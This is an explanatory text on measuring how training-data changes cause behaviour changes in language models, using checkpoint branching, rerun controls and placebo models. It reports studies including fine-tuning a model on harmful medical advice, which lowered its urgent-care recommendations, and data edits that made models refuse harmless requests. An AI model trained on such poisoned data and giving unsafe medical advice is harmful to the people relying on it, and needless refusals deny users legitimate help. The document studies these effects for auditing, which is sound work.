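In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tracked when two open models, OLMo 2 1B and 7B, learned facts and exam questions. They counted an item as learned at the first checkpoint from which the model answered it correctly at every checkpoint up to step 10,000 for the 1B model or step 30,000 for the 7B. The 1B model had learned at least 80% of its items by step 4,000, and the 7B model by step 3,000. New data introduced at step 1,000 could therefore have seemed to cause large gains, whatever it contained.

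Learning curves also bend, which makes them hard to extrapolate. Suppose a model's loss falls from 3.40 at step 5,000 to 3.18 at step 10,000, and would reach 3.06 at step 15,000 if nobody changed the data. At step 10,000, an engineer adds a dataset that has no effect on the loss. A before-and-after comparison would suggest that the dataset lowered the loss by 0.12. Extending the earlier decline as a straight line predicts a loss of 2.96 at step 15,000, so the dataset would instead appear to have raised the loss by 0.10.

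*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluation choices among the factors that researchers have linked to abilities that seem to appear suddenly. Suppose a test requires a ten-token answer and gives no credit if any token is wrong. If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily through 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and errors are independent, the score goes from 0.6% to 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. A developer who changed the training data just before the last measurement could easily credit the new data with a jump that the existing trend would have produced anyway.

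Developers also tend to introduce new data late in training, when they are lowering the learning rate. Smaller steps let the weights settle, which usually reduces the loss whatever the data. Suppose the loss is 2.60 at step 10,000, and the developer runs four branches from there to step 12,000:

| | Learning rate unchanged | Learning rate lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 2.56 | 2.47 |
| New data | 2.53 | 2.40 |

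A developer who ran only the bottom-right branch would see the loss fall by 0.20. The new data accounts for 0.03 of that at the old learning rate and 0.07 at the lower one. If the developer was going to lower the rate anyway, 0.07 is the relevant effect.

### Rerunning from a checkpoint

The logic is the same as for branching a conversation, but there is more to copy:

1. Restore the weights and the optimiser state from one checkpoint. The optimiser turns each batch's errors into changes to the weights, and common optimisers such as AdamW use running averages of past batches to do this.
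2. Resume the learning-rate schedule at the same point, and feed both branches the same batches in the same order.
3. Change one thing in the treated branch. If documents go in, remove the same number of tokens elsewhere, so that both branches train on equal amounts of text.
4. Repeat both branches with several random seeds, using the same seed for the two branches in each pair.
5. Compare the branches at equal step counts, preferably at several points.

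The developer should rerun the control branch even if the original training run shows what happened without the intervention. Restarting from a checkpoint can disturb training for a while, for example if the checkpoint lacks the optimiser state. Comparing a restarted treated branch with the original run would count this disturbance as an effect of the intervention. If the control branch is restarted too, both branches share the disturbance, and it largely cancels when the developer subtracts one branch's results from the other's.

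As with conversation prefixes, an effect measured from one checkpoint may not hold for others, so the developer also needs checkpoints from other stages of training and from other runs.

### Replacing documents and training again

Nadkarni and colleagues used this method to test which documents teach a model a fact. They took facts that the model had learned between two checkpoints and searched the data from that interval for related documents. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, these were documents mentioning both "Paris" and "France". They replaced those documents with unrelated ones, returned to the first checkpoint, and retrained the 1B model for 500 steps and the 7B model for 150. They kept the optimiser state, learning-rate schedule and order of the other documents the same. They ran each version five times, including the version with the original data.

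The replaced documents made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the data. Without them the models learned fewer of the target facts, but their accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than they would have got by always guessing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name stopped the learning completely, but this meant changing 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on the other facts barely changed, so general damage to training does not explain the result. Moving relevant documents earlier in training instead led the models to learn more of the facts early, but not all of them.

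A second case study examined gender stereotypes about professions. The models were better at identifying whom a pronoun referred to when its gender matched the stereotype. Swapping the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned those professions reduced this difference in accuracy in both models.

The third used multiple-choice questions from the benchmarks MMLU, OpenBookQA and SciQ. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced about 1,000 documents per question, choosing those that best matched the question and its answer. One search method compared keywords and the other compared vectors representing meaning. The table shows average accuracy on the target questions over three runs:

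| Model and benchmark | Original data | Keyword matches replaced | Meaning matches replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

The researchers chose questions that the model had just learned, so its accuracy on them at the starting checkpoint was 0% by definition. On SciQ, the 1B model reached 48.3% with the keyword-matched documents removed, while the control branch reached 89.8%, so the removal lowered accuracy by 41.5 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison would show only the rise from 0% to 48.3%, which would suggest that removing the relevant documents had taught the model the answers.

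The first column also shows why the control needs rerunning. The original run answered all of these questions correctly, by definition, but retraining on identical data gave only 78.0% to 89.8% accuracy. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute the variation between identical runs to noise from spreading the computation over many processors. Some of the original correct answers were therefore luck, and the drop on retraining is regression to the mean. For the 7B model on OpenBookQA, comparing the keyword branch with the original run would give a loss of 34.7 points, compared with 12.7 points using the rerun control. The smallest effect in the table, 3.8 points on MMLU, could be noise, since it is based on three runs of each version.

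### Checkpoints that look alike

A developer who no longer has the right checkpoint might consider substituting a similar one from another run. Truong (2026) tested whether checkpoints that look alike respond alike to the same intervention in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*. The models were one-layer networks learning to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. The intervention tripled the weight decay for 200 steps and then restored it. Weight decay is a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

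Truong took 114 checkpoints from 20 runs and continued each one three times with the pulse and three times without it. The two branches in each pair started from the same weights and optimiser state and received identical batches. Truong measured the response 500 steps after the branch point, as the difference between the two branches in the base-10 logarithm of the loss on held-out sums.

Before measuring anything, Truong ran the control branch twice from each of three checkpoints, taken early, midway and late in training. The two runs had to match in every bit of the weights, optimiser state and raw outputs. Equal accuracy would have been too weak a test, because two runs can diverge and still round to the same score. The software also checked that no branch shared memory with the saved checkpoint, because training one branch could otherwise change the starting point of the next. Large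 models trained across many processors may not pass such an exact test, in which case researchers have to measure the noise with repeated control runs instead.

The repeated pairs make it possible to separate real differences between checkpoints from noise:

ρ = σ²(checkpoint)/(σ²(checkpoint) + σ²(continuation)) = 0.1334/(0.1334 + 0.0094) ≈ 0.93.

The first variance describes how much the response differs between checkpoints, and the second describes how much it differs between repeated pairs from one checkpoint. Truong grouped the checkpoints by weight size and training loss, and removed the average differences between groups and between runs before calculating ρ. Even so, the pulse's effect on the loss typically varied by a factor of about 2.3 between checkpoints, compared with about 1.25 between repeats, so checkpoints with similar weight size and training loss often responded differently.

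More detailed measurements did not clearly solve the problem. Truong first matched checkpoints from different runs by their weight size and losses. Adding 15 measures of the weights, internal representations and optimiser brought the matched checkpoints' responses 16.1% closer. As a placebo, Truong kept the part of each new measure that the basic ones could predict and shuffled the rest between runs. The median improvement was still 12.9%, and 30% of the shuffles did at least as well as the real measures. The test could reliably detect only a signal several times stronger than the one in the real measures, so the new measures may still be weakly related to the response. Within a single run, they helped predict the response, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.46, but Truong has not yet replicated that result on new runs.

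### Following an edit through fine-tuning

An intervention's effect can grow or fade as training continues, so one final comparison may miss most of what happened. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, measured effects throughout fine-tuning. They studied abstention, meaning that a model declines to answer a question nobody can answer reliably. Their measure at each training step t was

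ΔRₜ = Rₜ(edited data) − Rₜ(original data),

where R is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Every run started from the same base model and used the same data order.

To choose which examples to edit, Luo and colleagues used influence functions. These estimate how a behaviour f would change if one training example z counted slightly more:

I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase the loss on z, ∇f is the direction that increases the behaviour, and H describes how the training loss curves around the current weights. The researchers called examples with the highest scores "helpful" and those with the lowest "harmful". They took 2.5% of the training data from one end of the ranking and replaced the responses with refusals to give a definite answer. They also made the same edits to random examples. The table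 shows the resulting abstention rates on unanswerable questions:

| Model | No edits | Random examples | "Helpful" examples | "Harmful" examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Comparing against the unedited run removes the trend, and comparing against random edits shows how much the choice of examples matters. For Gemma, editing the "harmful" examples raised abstention by 7.4 points and editing random ones raised it by 5.5, so selecting by influence added only about 2 points. The same kind of selection added about 10 points in OLMo 2 1B. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects in all four models.

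Edits to "helpful" examples often produced a large early rise that then faded, while the effect of editing "harmful" ones tended to build up later. A researcher who stopped early could therefore rank the two in the wrong order. As a side effect, the edited models also declined some answerable questions. In a separate test of safety refusals, editing "helpful" examples halved OLMo 2 7B's score on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, from 0.516 to 0.252, while random edits left it at 0.504.

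All of these branches began at the start of fine-tuning, so they show the effect of training on edited data throughout. Introducing the same edits halfway may have a different effect.

### Comparing only the old model with the new one

Auditors often have only two models, one from before a change and one from after. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automated method for this situation. Both models answer the same prompts, and a third model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a description of how they differ. A judge model then uses that description to score new answers without being told which model wrote them. The description counts as validated if the scores separate the two models better than chance, after a correction for testing many descriptions.

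On prompts about personality and values, the method validated an average of 108 of 135 descriptions for a Llama model further trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. It validated 41 for a model whose weights researchers had edited to change ten facts, and none for a model trained to forget Harry Potter. But on prompts about people and other named subjects, it validated 10 of 50 descriptions for that last model, which gave vaguer and less accurate answers than the original.

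This comparison shows whether and how two models differ on a set of prompts. For the edited facts, it also gives a causal effect, because the model would not have changed without the edits. The edited model kept drifting towards Albania and the USSR, and Pope and colleagues link this to the edited facts, one of which concerned Tirana. Comparing the two models establishes that the edits caused the drift, but showing that those particular facts mattered would require a third model with ten unrelated edits.

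The same applies to fine-tuning. A company deciding whether to release a fine-tuned model or keep the old one can compare the two. But to find out whether the Harry Potter training caused the vague answers, it has to rule out that any further training of that length would have done so, which requires training a branch for as long on other text. Pope and colleagues accordingly qualify their results, noting that a validated description need not be an accurate causal account in every detail.

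Ciaperoni and colleagues want auditors and regulators to have explanations of the behavioural change itself. They define a behavioural shift as a change between successive checkpoints that exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 10 percentage points. By that definition, a behaviour that ordinary training was already raising by 12 points per checkpoint would count as a shift at every checkpoint. They therefore also ask for a placebo model that undergoes similar training without the content under test.

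In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on harmful medical advice and, as a placebo, trained another copy on correct advice with the same settings. On 93 prompts describing emergencies, the starting model recommended urgent care 29.0% of the time. The harmful training lowered that rate, with a 95% interval for the change of −29.0 to −8.6 percentage points. The placebo training did not change it significantly, with an interval of −4.3 to +18.3 points. If correct advice raised the rate, the drop from the starting model understates the damage done by the harmful content. The difference between the two fine-tuned models is a better estimate of that damage.

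Ciaperoni and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. Copying activations from the starting model into a late layer of the harmful one raised its urgent-care rate by 11.8 points, while the same procedure had no significant effect on the placebo. This is good evidence that the layer carries part of the harmful change. They also measured how much each word in a prompt influenced the answer. In one representative prompt, the word "mild" had gained the most influence compared with the starting model. Medical training of any kind might make a model more sensitive to words about symptoms, so this result also needs to be compared with the placebo.

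### Short branches and small models

The compute needed for branching is roughly the number of branches times their length. To compare three versions of the data with the 1B model, Nadkarni and colleagues ran five branches of 500 steps on each version, or 7,500 steps in all. Continuing all 15 branches from step 1,500 to step 10,000 would have taken 127,500 steps. Several interventions can share a control arm to save compute. With four treated versions, the most efficient split gives the control twice as many runs as each treated version.

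Cutting the number of repeats is riskier. If the score varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the standard error of the difference is 2.0 points with three runs per arm and 1.1 with ten. Three runs per arm are therefore enough to detect a 30-point loss on SciQ, but not a 3-point side effect.

A short branch measures an early effect, which may fade. Banaei and colleagues found that most of the gain from early documents did. Longer branches are noisier. In Truong's experiment, ρ fell from 0.93 at 500 steps to 0.59 at 1,000 and 0.53 at 2,000, mainly because repeated continuations from the same checkpoint drifted apart. At 2,000 steps, a researcher would have to average about 12 pairs per checkpoint to match the reliability of one pair at 500.

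Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. Truong warns that the addition task may have unusually structured training dynamics. The smallest model that Lesci and colleagues studied showed none of the lasting memorisation they found in larger ones. A developer can run the same branches at two or three model sizes to see whether the effect grows, shrinks or changes sign. If it does, the developer will need at least one branch from the large model.
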